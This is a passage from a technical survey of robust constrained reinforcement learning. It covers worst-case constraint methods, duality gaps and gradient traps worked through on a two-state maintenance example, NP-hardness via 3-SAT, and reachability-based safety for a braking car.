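Only the methods with a robust constraint reduced the overshoot much. R3C's advantage over the robust-constraint version is well within the spread of the results, about 0.05 for overshoot and 80 for return. None of the methods made the policies reliably safe. An average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit in the four tasks whose limits are listed in the paper's main text, where it is 0.1 or 0.115. But in one task, which used a walking robot with altered thigh lengths, the robust policies stayed so far below the limit that Mankowitz and colleagues thought they might be too conservative.

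### One adversary or two

Russel and colleagues simplify the full RCMDP when they derive the training algorithm. They argue that reward and constraint costs arise in the same run, so both should be evaluated under a single worst model. The designer can choose the worst model for either the main objective or the constraint, and their published algorithm uses the one for the main objective. In the two-state example, this evaluates maintenance at p = 0.25, where requests succeed most often. A policy with x = 8/57 then appears feasible, but at p = 0.75 its maintenance return is 0.034, about a third of the minimum. Using the constraint's worst model would avoid the violation but overstate the guaranteed reward as 1.900.

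*Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021) replaces the two returns with a single weighted sum and lets one adversary minimise it. This doesn't solve the problem, because in the example the adversary chooses p = 0.25 whenever the weight on maintenance is below 1. The experiment in the 2020 paper applies the algorithm to an inventory problem and reports the returns but not the constraint costs, so it doesn't test for such failures.

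Wang and colleagues criticise the methods of Russel and colleagues and of Mankowitz and colleagues for combining a robust estimate of the returns with an ordinary policy update, which may not improve the policy. They object in particular that the updates ignore how the worst model changes with the policy. This objection is only partly right, because when the worst model is unique, the envelope theorem implies that the gradient of the worst-case return is the same as if that model were fixed. Both methods have more serious errors. Russel and colleagues use one model for two returns, and the agents of Mankowitz and colleagues gather their states in the nominal environment, although the correct gradient averages over the states that the policy would visit in the worst model.

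Wang and colleagues instead propose a robust primal-dual method. Each round calculates the worst-case reward and the worst-case constraint value, each under its own worst model. It then adjusts the multiplier λ much as PPO-Lagrangian does, but according to the worst case, and moves the policy along the true gradient of the weighted sum. A small penalty on λ², which shrinks over time, steadies the updates. They also prove that λ never needs to exceed 2/(ζ(1−γ)) when rewards are between 0 and 1, where ζ is the margin by which some policy meets the constraint in every model. For ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 400, and it grows as the constraint becomes harder to meet.

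The method provably converges to a point where small changes no longer help, and the resulting policy is provably robustly feasible. The proof doesn't show that this policy earns the highest guaranteed reward. For contamination sets, a version of the method learns from samples of the nominal environment. This version has to smooth the worst-case return because the adversary can switch abruptly from one state to another as the policy changes.

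Two methods from 2025 work without a multiplier. Ma and colleagues' Rectified Robust Policy Optimization checks the worst-case constraint in each round. If the policy violates it by more than a fixed tolerance, the next update improves only the constraint. Otherwise, the method updates the policy to raise the worst-case reward above the best value found so far, and stores the best feasible policy. The guarantee is weakest for large uncertainty sets, because the bounds on both lost reward and constraint violation contain a term proportional to the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two of its models. Ma and colleagues added this term after discussion during peer review exposed an error in the original proof.

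Their main experiment uses a 4-by-6 grid with a short route past obstacles and a longer one that stays clear of them. The agent's moves always succeed in training, but it sometimes slips during testing. The robust method stayed safe in the worst case, while its non-robust counterpart could violate the constraint, because a slip on the short route can lead to an obstacle.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) describes a method for runs of fixed length. The method draws samples for every state and action, builds an uncertainty set around the estimated model, and works backwards from the last step. At each step it computes the worst-case reward and constraint values separately, using a number added to the state to track the constraint. It also relaxes the constraint by a small amount for each remaining step, so that estimation errors don't exclude the best policy. If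 that amount is 0.01 and a run has 200 steps, the relaxation at the start is 2. The designer therefore needs either many samples or a stricter limit than the one that matters.

### A test with optimal-transport perturbations

Queeney and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the worst model in an optimal-transport set draws a next state from the nominal model and then shifts it by an amount that depends only on the state, the action and the drawn next state. A program can therefore collect ordinary experience and shift the recorded next states afterwards, so it needs no adversary during data collection and no control over the simulator's settings.

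Two extra neural networks choose the shifts, one to lower the estimated future reward and one to raise the estimated future cost. Each network scales the change in state from one step to the next. For example, if a car moved from 10.00 to 10.50 metres, a 2% shift puts it at 10.49 or 10.51, whichever is worse. The critics learn from the shifted states, and the policy update is otherwise unchanged. In the experiments, the shift averaged 2% per coordinate over all recorded steps, so the networks could use larger shifts where those did the most damage. Scaling can't represent a gust from the side if the car is driving exactly straight, because its sideways position doesn't change.

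The experiment covered five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking and running on two legs, and walking and running on four. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, and the cost limit was 100. All methods used the same safe learning algorithm, which updates the policy to lower cost when it is over the limit and to raise reward otherwise. Each method trained for a million steps with five seeds. The trained policies then ran in environments with altered physics. Reward and cost in the table are relative to the non-robust policies in the same environments.

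| Training | Test cases within the limit | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary controls 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Adversary controls 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
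| Risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU) | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

The optimal-transport method and the stronger adversary produced about equally safe policies, but the adversary interferes with the robot itself during training. In the two four-legged tasks, this gave adversarial training the highest safety cost of any method during training, even though its finished policies had almost none. The optimal-transport method had the lowest overall safety cost during training, which matters if the robot has to learn in the real world.

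Domain randomisation trains one policy across many simulator settings and constrains its average cost. Even when training included half of the test environments, the policy exceeded the cost limit in almost a quarter of cases. A policy can meet a limit on average while exceeding it in some settings. For example, a policy with costs of 40 on dry roads and 160 on wet ones meets an average limit of 100 if both are equally common. When the designer randomised a different parameter from the one that changed in the test, domain randomisation was hardly safer than no defence. RAMU, an earlier method by Queeney and Benosman, guards against bad distributions over models instead of the single worst model. It earned slightly more reward than the optimal-transport method but met the limit less often.

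The remaining 13% of failures are consistent with the theory, because the guarantee covers only models inside the set and the test environments could lie outside it. The networks that search for the worst shift also do so only approximately. The experiment suggests that the method is a useful defence against moderate changes in physics, but the constraint did not hold in every plausible environment.

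### From simulation to real robots

SPiDR, the method whose cost bound appeared earlier, takes its estimate of the uncertainty from disagreement between simulators. As and colleagues run each action in several copies of the simulator with different physical settings and measure the variance of the predicted next states. They then add a penalty to the cost:

penalised cost = c(s,a) + w × the sum of the variances over all state coordinates.

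The penalty is small where the simulators agree and large where they don't, such as when a small change in friction might make the robot stumble, so the policy learns to avoid those situations. The program doesn't have to search for a worst model, so any CMDP method can use the penalised cost. As and colleagues varied the number of simulator copies in three simulated tasks, and eight copies were enough to keep the cost within the limit in all three.

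The SPiDR paper tested its method on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Each method was trained with five seeds, and each resulting policy was run five times on the car or ten times on the legged robot. Domain randomisation satisfied the constraint in simulation on both robots but clearly violated it on the real machines. SPiDR satisfied it in both settings. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward because its more cautious policies didn't overshoot the target. On the legged robot, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of its trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials. RAMU used its default settings, so more careful tuning might have improved its results.

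The safety proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the mismatch term in the earlier bound, which depends on the real system. Disagreement among the simulated copies is a good substitute for that term only if the real system is close to the simulated settings. If all the copies leave out the same effect, such as play in the steering, they will agree and the penalty will be zero where it is needed. The tests on real robots are therefore important evidence, but they cover only two machines.

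### How large the set should be

If the set is too small, it may exclude the real environment. If it is too large, there may be no policy that meets the constraint. With enough data, a designer can derive the size from statistics. Russel and colleagues centre an L₁ ball on the estimated transition probabilities and give it the radius

ψ = √[(2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ)],

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of recorded transitions from the state and action in question. With probability at least 1−δ, the true probabilities then lie inside the ball for every state and action.

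These balls are often very large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 100 samples per pair and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.52, which lets the adversary move 26% of the probability at every step. With 10,000 samples per pair, it can still move 2.6%. With 1,000 states and 100 samples per pair, the radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L₁ distance between two distributions, so the set contains every transition model.

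Uncertainty sets must be much smaller when runs are long. With γ = 0.99, a cost limit of 5 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the earlier bound of Lobel and Parr guarantees feasibility only up to a shift of about 0.05%, even for a policy with no cost in the nominal model. Shrinking the set to that radius in the 10-state problem would take about 24 million samples per state-action pair.

The choice of δ also needs care, because δ is the probability that the set misses the true model. Russel and colleagues call it the confidence level and use 0.9 in their inventory experiment, which, taken literally, guarantees only a 10% chance that the set contains the true model. The effect on the radius is modest, though. In the 10-state problem with 100 samples, the radius would be 0.46 for δ = 0.9 and 0.51 for δ = 0.1.

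Such formulas don't help with neural networks and continuous states, where an agent rarely sees the same state twice, so designers choose the size of the uncertainty set by hand. Mankowitz and colleagues selected three simulator settings for each task and describe this as common practice, because engineers often know which parts of a machine vary. Queeney and colleagues fixed the average shift at 2%, and As and colleagues set the penalty weight w empirically. None of these choices provides a probability that the real environment lies inside the set. Designers can test a policy on settings not used in training, but the poor result for domain randomisation with the wrong parameter shows that they still need to know what is likely to change.

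## Why the worst-case constrained problem is hard to solve

An MDP with only constraints or only uncertain dynamics can be solved efficiently, at least if it is small and finite. Lagrangian methods solve the constrained MDP (CMDP), and dynamic programming solves the unconstrained robust MDP if the uncertainty set is rectangular. The robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) combines constraints with uncertain dynamics and is harder to solve. Optimizing its Lagrangian can lead to the wrong policies, gradient methods can get stuck at bad policies, and with many constraints, even finding a policy that meets them all can take impractically long.

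### One transition model, one combined return

A Lagrangian method turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. If reward and cost both come from the same transition model p, then for a fixed multiplier λ the difference

V_r(π, p) − λV_c(π, p)

is the return of a single combined reward, r − λc. Finding the best policy for that λ is an ordinary MDP.

The constrained problem maximizes, over policies, the minimum of the Lagrangian over λ. The policy is chosen first, and if it violates the constraint, λ can grow without limit and push the value to minus infinity. The Lagrangian dual reverses the order, so λ is chosen first and the policy is then optimized for that λ. The dual value is never below the true optimum because, for every λ, the best feasible policy can still be chosen, and its Lagrangian value is at least its reward. The difference between the two values is the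 duality gap, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) outlines the usual proof that CMDPs have no duality gap. The combined return is linear in the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state. These measures form a convex set, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped using a standard minimax theorem.

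The two-state machine from the previous section shows the proof at work. The policy requests maintenance with probability x, each request fails with probability p, and the discounted maintenance time must be at least ρ = 0.1. Suppose the designer knows that p is 0.5. Working time and maintenance time always add up to 2, so with λ = 1 the Lagrangian is

(2 − maintenance) + (maintenance − 0.1) = 1.9

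for every policy. The constrained optimum, at x = 4/19, also has a reward of 1.9, so there is no gap. The multiplier alone doesn't single out the best policy, but the best policy is at least among those that maximise the Lagrangian.

If p can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the proof fails because the reward has its worst case at p = 0.25 and maintenance has its worst case at p = 0.75. No combined reward in a single model can therefore reproduce the Lagrangian.

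*Robust Markov Decision Processes* studies a different duality, between the policy and the adversary. In an unconstrained problem with a rectangular uncertainty set, the guaranteed return is the same whichever of them is fixed first, and rectangularity is in some sense the weakest assumption that ensures such properties. This result concerns one return at a time, so it doesn't rule out a Lagrangian duality gap in the constrained problem.

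### The gap in the two-state example

With γ = 0.5, the worst-case reward of the machine is 16/(8+3x) and its worst-case maintenance is 2x/(8+x). The Lagrangian is therefore

L(x, λ) = 16/(8+3x) + λ[2x/(8+x) − 0.1].

As x increases from 0 to 1, L only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises, so its maximum is always at one of the two ends. The maximum is at x = 0 when λ is below 27/11 (about 2.45) and at x = 1 when λ is above it. It is lowest at λ = 27/11, where L is equal at both ends, so the dual value is 193/110, about 1.755.

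| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case maintenance | Lagrangian at λ = 27/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never request, x = 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Constrained optimum, x = 8/19 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| Always request, x = 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The true optimum is 19/11, about 1.727, so the gap is 3/110, about 0.027. That is only 1.6% of the optimum, but the policies that the Lagrangian selects are much further off. One does no maintenance, and the other does more than twice what the constraint requires. The policy the designer wants has almost the lowest Lagrangian value of any x.

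The gap can be explained with a graph of guaranteed reward against guaranteed maintenance. With a single model, the achievable points lie on a straight line. When p is uncertain, they lie on a curve that sags below the straight line joining its ends. The dual value is the height of that line where guaranteed maintenance is 0.1, but an ordinary policy can only reach the curve. The gap shrinks as p becomes less uncertain, falling to about 0.003 if p lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

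Ma and colleagues published this example as the first proof that an RCMDP can have a non-zero gap, and their general formulas agree with the values above. However, their numerical illustration is wrong. It sets ρ = 1, which no policy can meet because the most maintenance any policy can guarantee is 2/9, and their formula then gives an optimal request probability of 8. They report a gap of 21/22, calculated as the constrained optimum minus the dual value, but that difference can't be positive in a maximisation problem. At ρ = 0.1, the same subtraction gives −3/110. Their theorem is still correct, because the gap is non-zero for every ρ strictly between 0 and 2/9.

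### Drawing one policy for the whole run

An agent can reach the straight line by tossing a biased coin before each run. For example, with probability 0.45 it requests maintenance at every opportunity during the run, and otherwise it never requests it. Its guaranteed maintenance is then 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, and its guaranteed reward is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 16/11 = 193/110, which equals the dual value.

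In an ordinary CMDP, some memoryless policy has the same returns as such a mixture. Here, the matching policy depends on the unknown p. It needs x = 0.421 if p is 0.75 and x = 0.373 if p is 0.25, so no single x matches the mixture in both cases.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang group that studied false observations) proves the general result. The agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of each run and keeps it to the end. The paper defines the robust return of a mixture as the weighted average of its members' robust returns, which in effect lets the adversary see which policy was drawn before picking a model. The robust returns for the reward and the constraints are then linear in the mixing weights, and strong duality holds if some mixture strictly satisfies the constraints.

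Ma and colleagues object that this redefines the problem, since the usual RCMDP allows policies that randomise at every step but not a single random choice of policy for the whole run. The change also matters for safety because the constraint holds only on average over these choices. In the example, 55% of runs include no maintenance. Such a mixture may be suitable for a maintenance budget but is a poor choice for collision avoidance.

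Zhang and colleagues find the weights by playing a repeated game. In each round, one player chooses the best policy for the current multipliers, and the other adjusts the multipliers with a standard online-learning rule. The game stops once the estimated gap is small, and the output is an equal mixture of all the policies chosen. As printed, their Lagrangian subtracts λ times the amount by which the constraint return exceeds its minimum. This would reward violations, so an implementation should add the term instead.

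The difficult step is choosing the best policy for given multipliers. In an MDP, a program can pick the best action in each state based on the estimated future return. When the problem has both a constraint and an uncertainty set, the worst-case models for the reward and the constraint depend on the whole policy, so the best action in one state can depend on the actions chosen in other states. Zhang and colleagues solve this step efficiently for contamination sets, where robustness amounts to planning with a shorter horizon. They tested the method on a car-racing task. For general sets, they prove that choosing actions state by state fails. Strong duality guarantees that good multipliers exist, but a program may still be unable to find the policies that go with them.

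### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

Most practical methods improve the policy by following a gradient. This finds the best policy for any given λ in a finite CMDP, because the problem is then an ordinary MDP, but it can fail in an RCMDP.

In the two-state example with λ = 2.7, always requesting maintenance is best, with a Lagrangian value of 1.785, compared with 1.730 for never requesting it. But if the policy starts with x below about 0.22, a small increase in x reduces the reward at p = 0.25 by more than it increases the weighted maintenance term at p = 0.75. Gradient ascent therefore lowers x to zero and stays there.

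Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2024 that such traps exist for every discount factor, even with only two transition models. In their example, switching from action a₂ to a₁ improves the objective under one model and worsens the constraint under the other. The two gradients cancel, so a gradient method can get stuck at the policy that always chooses a₂, although always choosing a₁ is clearly better. The loss can be as large as 3γ/(16(1−γ)), which at γ = 0.9 is about 1.7 on a scale where the highest possible return is 10. This can happen even when λ is the multiplier that solves the dual.

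The trap also makes training unstable. Suppose a program re-optimises the machine's policy by gradient ascent after every small change in λ. If the machine starts with no maintenance, λ has to rise to 3 before requests become worthwhile, and x then jumps to 1. The machine then does too much maintenance, so λ falls, but x doesn't return to 0 until λ is about 2.0. The cycle repeats without ever reaching x = 8/19. In a CMDP, the program could average the occupancy measures of the successive policies. With several transition models, a policy has a different occupancy measure in each, so there is no single average to take.

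A method can avoid this failure by adjusting λ faster than the policy and damping λ's swings, for instance with a penalty on λ² like that of Wang and colleagues. Such a method can settle close to x = 8/19. Ma and colleagues likewise note that a non-zero duality gap doesn't rule out a primal-dual method that converges to the optimum.

### The epigraph form

Kitamura and colleagues tried to avoid the sum of gradients altogether. Their epigraph form sets a target y for the reward and asks whether any policy reaches it while meeting the constraint. In terms of reward, the quantity to minimise is

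Δ_y(π) = max{y − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − κ}.

A target y is achievable if some policy brings Δ_y to zero or below. An outer loop raises y if such a policy is found and lowers it otherwise, halving the range of candidate targets each time.

In the two-state example, a reward target of y = 1.75 is infeasible because it requires x to be at most 0.381, while the maintenance requirement needs x to be at least 0.421. A target of y = 1.70 is feasible because it allows x up to 0.471. Halving the range from 0 to 2 ten times locates the optimum to within 0.002. The search converges to the true optimum of 19/11, not to the dual value.

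For each target, an inner loop follows only the gradient of whichever term in Δ_y is currently larger, so the two gradients can't cancel as they do in the Lagrangian. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this loop always ends near the best policy. They concluded that the whole method finds a policy within ε of the optimum after roughly ε⁻⁴ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, and called it the first algorithm with such a guarantee for RCMDPs.

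The epigraph method was compared with Lagrangian ones on small random problems with five constraints, using ten seeds. One test used an uncertainty set of five random transition models, another used a rectangular set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a third used a single model. The epigraph method quickly found feasible policies with a low objective cost in all three. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy with the rectangular set, and averaging its action probabilities failed with the five models.

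An erratum withdraws the main guarantee because the proof fails when two terms or two worst models tie. At a tie, the slope of the maximum can be any weighted average of the tied gradients, and the proof wrongly assumes that the smallest of these averages has the same size as the smallest gradient. In the erratum's counterexample, −1 and 1 both have size 1, but their average is 0. A gradient method can therefore stop at a tie even though following each gradient alone would improve the policy for the corresponding model.

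The epigraph form is still correct, and so is the outer search, provided that some method solves the inner problem. The experiments are still evidence that the method can work on small random problems. However, the inner loop is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

### A bad policy that no small change improves

The missing step can't be filled in general. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible models and no constraint in which gradient descent gets stuck.

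The example has two rooms and a costly state, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first model, action a₁ leads to room 1 from either room. Action a₂ leads from room 1 to the costly state, but an agent in room 2 stays there. The second model swaps the roles of the two rooms. An agent that always chooses a₁ never enters the costly state from either room. Its worst-case cost is 0.1, which comes entirely from runs that start in the costly state. An agent that always chooses a₂ has a worst-case cost of 0.505.

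Suppose the second agent occasionally tries a₁ in room 1. Its cost falls by about 0.04 per unit of probability moved to a₁ in the first model, but rises by about 7.3 in the second, where a₁ takes it out of the safe room. Trying a₁ in room 2 has the opposite effects. Since the adversary picks the worse model, every small change raises the worst-case cost. Only a large change in both rooms helps, so gradient descent with small steps stays near the bad policy.

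This uncertainty set isn't rectangular, because the same choice of model determines what happens in both rooms. An (s,a)-rectangular set avoids this problem when there is only one return to protect. But when a policy has to meet several constraints, the adversary in effect picks the constraint as well as the model, and this choice links the states again.

### A proof of NP-hardness

In the same 2026 paper, Kitamura and colleagues prove that deciding whether an RCMDP has a feasible policy is NP-hard, even under (s,a)-rectangularity. A method that solved every instance quickly would therefore also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Small or typical instances may still be manageable.

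The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. A typical clause is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

In the corresponding RCMDP, the adversary first sends the agent to a state that represents one of the clauses. The agent picks one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state, where it stays forever and chooses "true" or "false" at every step. Each clause has its own cost. With γ = 0.9, this cost is about 0.91 for each step in the state of one of the clause's variables if the choice satisfies the clause, and 1 if it doesn't.

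If an assignment satisfies all the clauses, the agent can follow it and keep the worst-case return of every cost at 8.18. If no such assignment exists, every policy has a worst-case return of at least 8.55 for at least one clause's cost. Randomising doesn't help, because a memoryless policy that randomises a variable's value raises the cost for some clause. With the limit set at 8.18, a feasible policy exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Getting within 0.36 of the lowest possible worst-case cost is no easier, since any method that did so would also solve the puzzle.

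Choosing a policy at random at the start of the run, as Zhang and colleagues do, doesn't make the limit easier to meet either. No policy can bring any of these costs below 8.18, so a mixture of policies meets the limit only if every policy in it does.

The construction needs one constraint for every clause, so the hardness proof doesn't apply to problems with a single constraint, such as Car-Run. With one constraint and an (s,a)-rectangular set, a designer can test feasibility by ignoring the reward and minimising the worst-case cost, which dynamic programming does efficiently. Finding the feasible policy with the most reward may still be hard, but this proof doesn't show whether it is.

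Second, the hard instances depend on the agent having no memory. An agent that remembered which clause it came from could satisfy that clause every time, even if its choices after different clauses conflicted, so all these instances would be feasible. The hardness therefore comes partly from requiring the policy to depend only on the current state, though other RCMDPs may still be hard for an agent with memory.

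### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Ma and colleagues responded to the duality gap with Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), which has no multiplier. It improves either the worst-case constraint or the worst-case reward, but not a weighted sum of the two. In the two-state example, RRPO raises x when there is too little guaranteed maintenance and lowers it when there is more than required, so x moves towards 8/19 from either side.

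Each update multiplies the probability of every action by

exp(ηQ(s,a)/(1−γ))

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here η is the step size and Q(s,a) is the estimated worst-case return after taking action a in state s, for whichever of the reward and the constraint the method is currently improving.

Under the corrected guarantee, the policy's expected reward after T rounds is at most O(1/√T) + O(c) below the optimum, where c is the diameter of the uncertainty set. The constraint violation has a bound of the same form. More training shrinks only the first term. A designer who can't accept any violation has to tighten the constraint in advance, and if the uncertainty set is large, there may be no policy that meets the tighter constraint.

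The second term comes from comparing two worst-case models, one for the policy before an update and one for the policy after it. The new policy visits different states under the two models, and the proof adds a term of at most 2/(1−γ)² times the total variation distance between the two visit distributions. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 20,000, so a distance of 0.001 can add 20 to the bound, when the highest possible return is 100.

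Ma and colleagues acknowledge that CRPO, the non-robust algorithm on which they based RRPO, should have an error of the same order. This agrees with the simulation lemma, under which ignoring a small change in the dynamics causes an error proportional to the size of the change. The theorem is therefore not a reason to prefer RRPO to CRPO, and the evidence for RRPO comes from the experiments.

The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability, even under the model that is worst for that policy. Ma and colleagues suggest starting runs from random states to ensure this. That is easy in a simulator, but on a real car it would mean starting some runs in the dangerous states that the policy is supposed to avoid.

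In the gridworld test from the previous section, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, -1 for hitting an obstacle, and -0.1 for any other move. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the grid adds 1 to a separate cost, and the cost return must stay below 0.2. RRPO learned the longer path away from the obstacles, while CRPO learned the short, riskier one.

The second test used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. Ma and colleagues added a cost for exceeding a speed of 0.06 and raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 for the worst case. Both methods reached the goal in the nominal environment, but RRPO had a much lower cost under the stronger gravity.

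These two tests compare a robust method with a non-robust one, so they show the benefit of evaluating the worst case, not of avoiding a multiplier. A third test, on a simulated running robot with an energy limit, is more relevant to whether avoiding a multiplier helps. RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust primal-dual method did. A robust method without the constraint earned the most but exceeded the limit. This is encouraging, but one robot is not enough to show that primal-dual methods generally do worse.

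### Which guarantees survive

The hardness result is consistent with RRPO's guarantee. In the instances built from 3-SAT, the adversary can send the agent to any clause, so the diameter c is 1, its largest possible value. The guarantee allows a large error in that case, and a method with such an error doesn't solve the 3-SAT problem.

Wang and colleagues proved that their robust primal-dual method converges to a point where small changes no longer help. That result also still holds, because they never claimed that the method finds the best policy. Their claim that it reaches a robustly feasible policy is more open to question, because when there are many constraints, no method can find such a policy quickly on every problem unless the logic puzzle can also be solved quickly.

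The hardness proof covers memoryless policies in problems with infinitely long, discounted runs, so it doesn't rule out the guarantee in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025). That paper studies runs of fixed length, and its policy has a form of memory because it uses a running number that tracks the constraint.

Kitamura and colleagues identified two conditions in 2026 under which gradient methods cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy when optimizing the worst case. The first is that every policy has a single worst transition model. The second is that, among each policy's worst models, one gives the highest future cost for every state and action. Both also require that runs can start in any state. The first condition covers ordinary CMDPs, which have only one transition model, and the second covers unconstrained robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular sets. An RCMDP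 can fail both, because two constraints may tie while having different worst models. Whether gradient methods can get stuck on unconstrained problems with s-rectangular sets is still open, although dynamic programming already solves these problems.

Even when these conditions hold, the bound on the number of updates is far too large to be useful in practice. It grows with (1−γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.9.

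A designer can also replace the worst case with something easier to compute. SPiDR, for example, penalizes disagreement between simulators instead. With a single averaged model and a fixed penalty, reward and cost combine into one return again, so the duality gap disappears. However, safety in the real environment then depends on the size of the penalty.

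## Safety at every step against the worst disturbance

Requiring that the car never enter an unsafe state, under any disturbance within a given bound, is stricter than limiting its average cost. No policy can meet this requirement from every starting point, so a designer must first find the states from which the car can stay safe. The designer can then train a policy to remain in those states, or add a filter that corrects the policy's actions as the car drives.

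### The safety value and the robust invariant set

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines a state s as safe if and only if h(s) ≥ 0, where h is a constraint function. For a car approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. If there are several requirements, h is the smallest of their values.

The next state s′ depends on the current state, the action a and a disturbance w, which an adversary picks within known bounds. The safety value of a state is the lowest h along the run that follows, under the best policy and the worst adversary:

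V_h(s) = max over policies of min over adversaries of min over t of h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s.

The robust invariant set contains every state with V_h(s) ≥ 0, and some policy keeps the car safe forever from any state in it. If the car starts outside the set, the adversary can eventually force a violation whatever the car does, even if h is positive and the car is currently safe.

The safety value satisfies a recursive equation:

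V_h(s) = min{h(s), max over a of min over w of V_h(s′)}.

The return of an ordinary MDP adds up rewards, but this equation counts only the worst moment, so a long stretch of safe driving can't make up for one crash.

### A car braking before a wall

Suppose the car moves at speed v, its brakes slow it by b, and a disturbance such as a downhill slope can cancel up to w of that braking. The car then needs a distance of

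v²/(2(b−w))

to stop. At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², that is 10 metres without a disturbance and 12.5 metres with w = 1 m/s². If d is the distance to the wall, the safety value is d − v²/(2(b−w)). The table shows three distances at 10 m/s, assuming that the car brakes fully from that point.

| Distance d | V_h without disturbance | V_h with disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | −1 | −3.5 | Hits the wall in both cases |
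| 11 m | 1 | −1.5 | Stops 1 m short, or hits the wall at 3.5 m/s |
| 13 m | 3 | 0.5 | Stops in time in both cases |

All three states are currently safe, since the car hasn't reached the wall. Between 10 and 12.5 metres, the outcome depends on the disturbance. At 11 metres, a constant disturbance causes a crash only if it exceeds about 0.45 m/s². A car in a state outside the robust invariant set may therefore avoid a crash in ordinary driving, but no policy can guarantee its safety.

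The set also limits what the car may do while it is still safe. At 13 metres, the car has to start braking, because coasting for a tenth of a second would take it to 12 metres, which is too close.

If the observed distance may be wrong by up to ε, the car has to assume that the wall is ε closer than it appears. With ε = 0.5 metres, it must start braking at a reading of 13 metres. If it waits for a reading of 12.5 metres, then in the worst case the true distance is 12 and it hits the wall at 2 m/s. If the speed may also be wrong, so that a car reading 10 m/s may be doing 10.5, it must allow 13.8 metres to stop, and the error in distance brings the total to 14.3.

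### Learning the set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes the safety value by solving an equation over the whole state space. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so it soon becomes impractical for robots. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) approximates the value with reinforcement learning instead.

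They first tested this on a problem much like the braking car. A point moves along a line, its position and speed must both stay between −2 and 2, and its acceleration is the sum of a control of at most 1 and a disturbance of at most 0.5. By the braking formula, a point moving at speed 1 needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without the disturbance and 1 with it. At speed 2 with the disturbance, it needs 4, the whole length of the line. The learned sets closely matched the exact ones with and without the disturbance.

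Unlike the earlier equations for the reward and cost returns, the recursive equation for the safety value isn't a contraction, so Li and colleagues replace its right-hand side with

(1−γ_h)h(s) + γ_h min{h(s), max over a of min over w of V_h(s′)},

where γ_h is a discount factor below 1. The new equation has a unique solution, which approaches the true safety value as γ_h approaches 1.

For any γ_h below 1, however, the solution is never lower than the true value, so a state from which failure is unavoidable can look safe. Suppose h is 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 from then on. With γ_h = 0.99, the discounted value is positive if the crash is 69 or more steps away. Li and colleagues' theory assumes that γ_h is close enough to 1 for such errors not to matter.

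### Two policies and two adversaries

A policy that only maximises the safety value would stop the car as far from the wall as it could. To earn reward as well, Li and colleagues train two policies together. The safety policy tries to keep h high, and the task policy seeks reward within the limits that the safety policy establishes. They call the procedure dual policy iteration. Each round has four steps:

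1. Calculate how low h can fall if the safety policy faces its worst adversary.
2. Change the safety policy so that in every state it takes the action with the highest worst-case safety value.
3. Calculate the reward return of the task policy against the adversary that lowers its reward most.
4. Improve the task policy, with a different goal inside and outside the safety policy's current invariant set.

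Inside the set, the task policy maximises its worst-case reward using only actions that keep the safety value at zero or above for every disturbance. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy, because seeking reward is pointless when the adversary can force a violation. The program may repeat the first two steps several times before running the others.

The task policy may need to randomise its actions because the reward adversary doesn't see which action the policy has drawn. Each state is therefore like a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which a predictable player loses. The safety policy can be deterministic without any loss.

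As the safety policy improves, its invariant set grows and never shrinks. The task policy therefore has more states and actions to choose from as training goes on, and the actions it already had remain safe.

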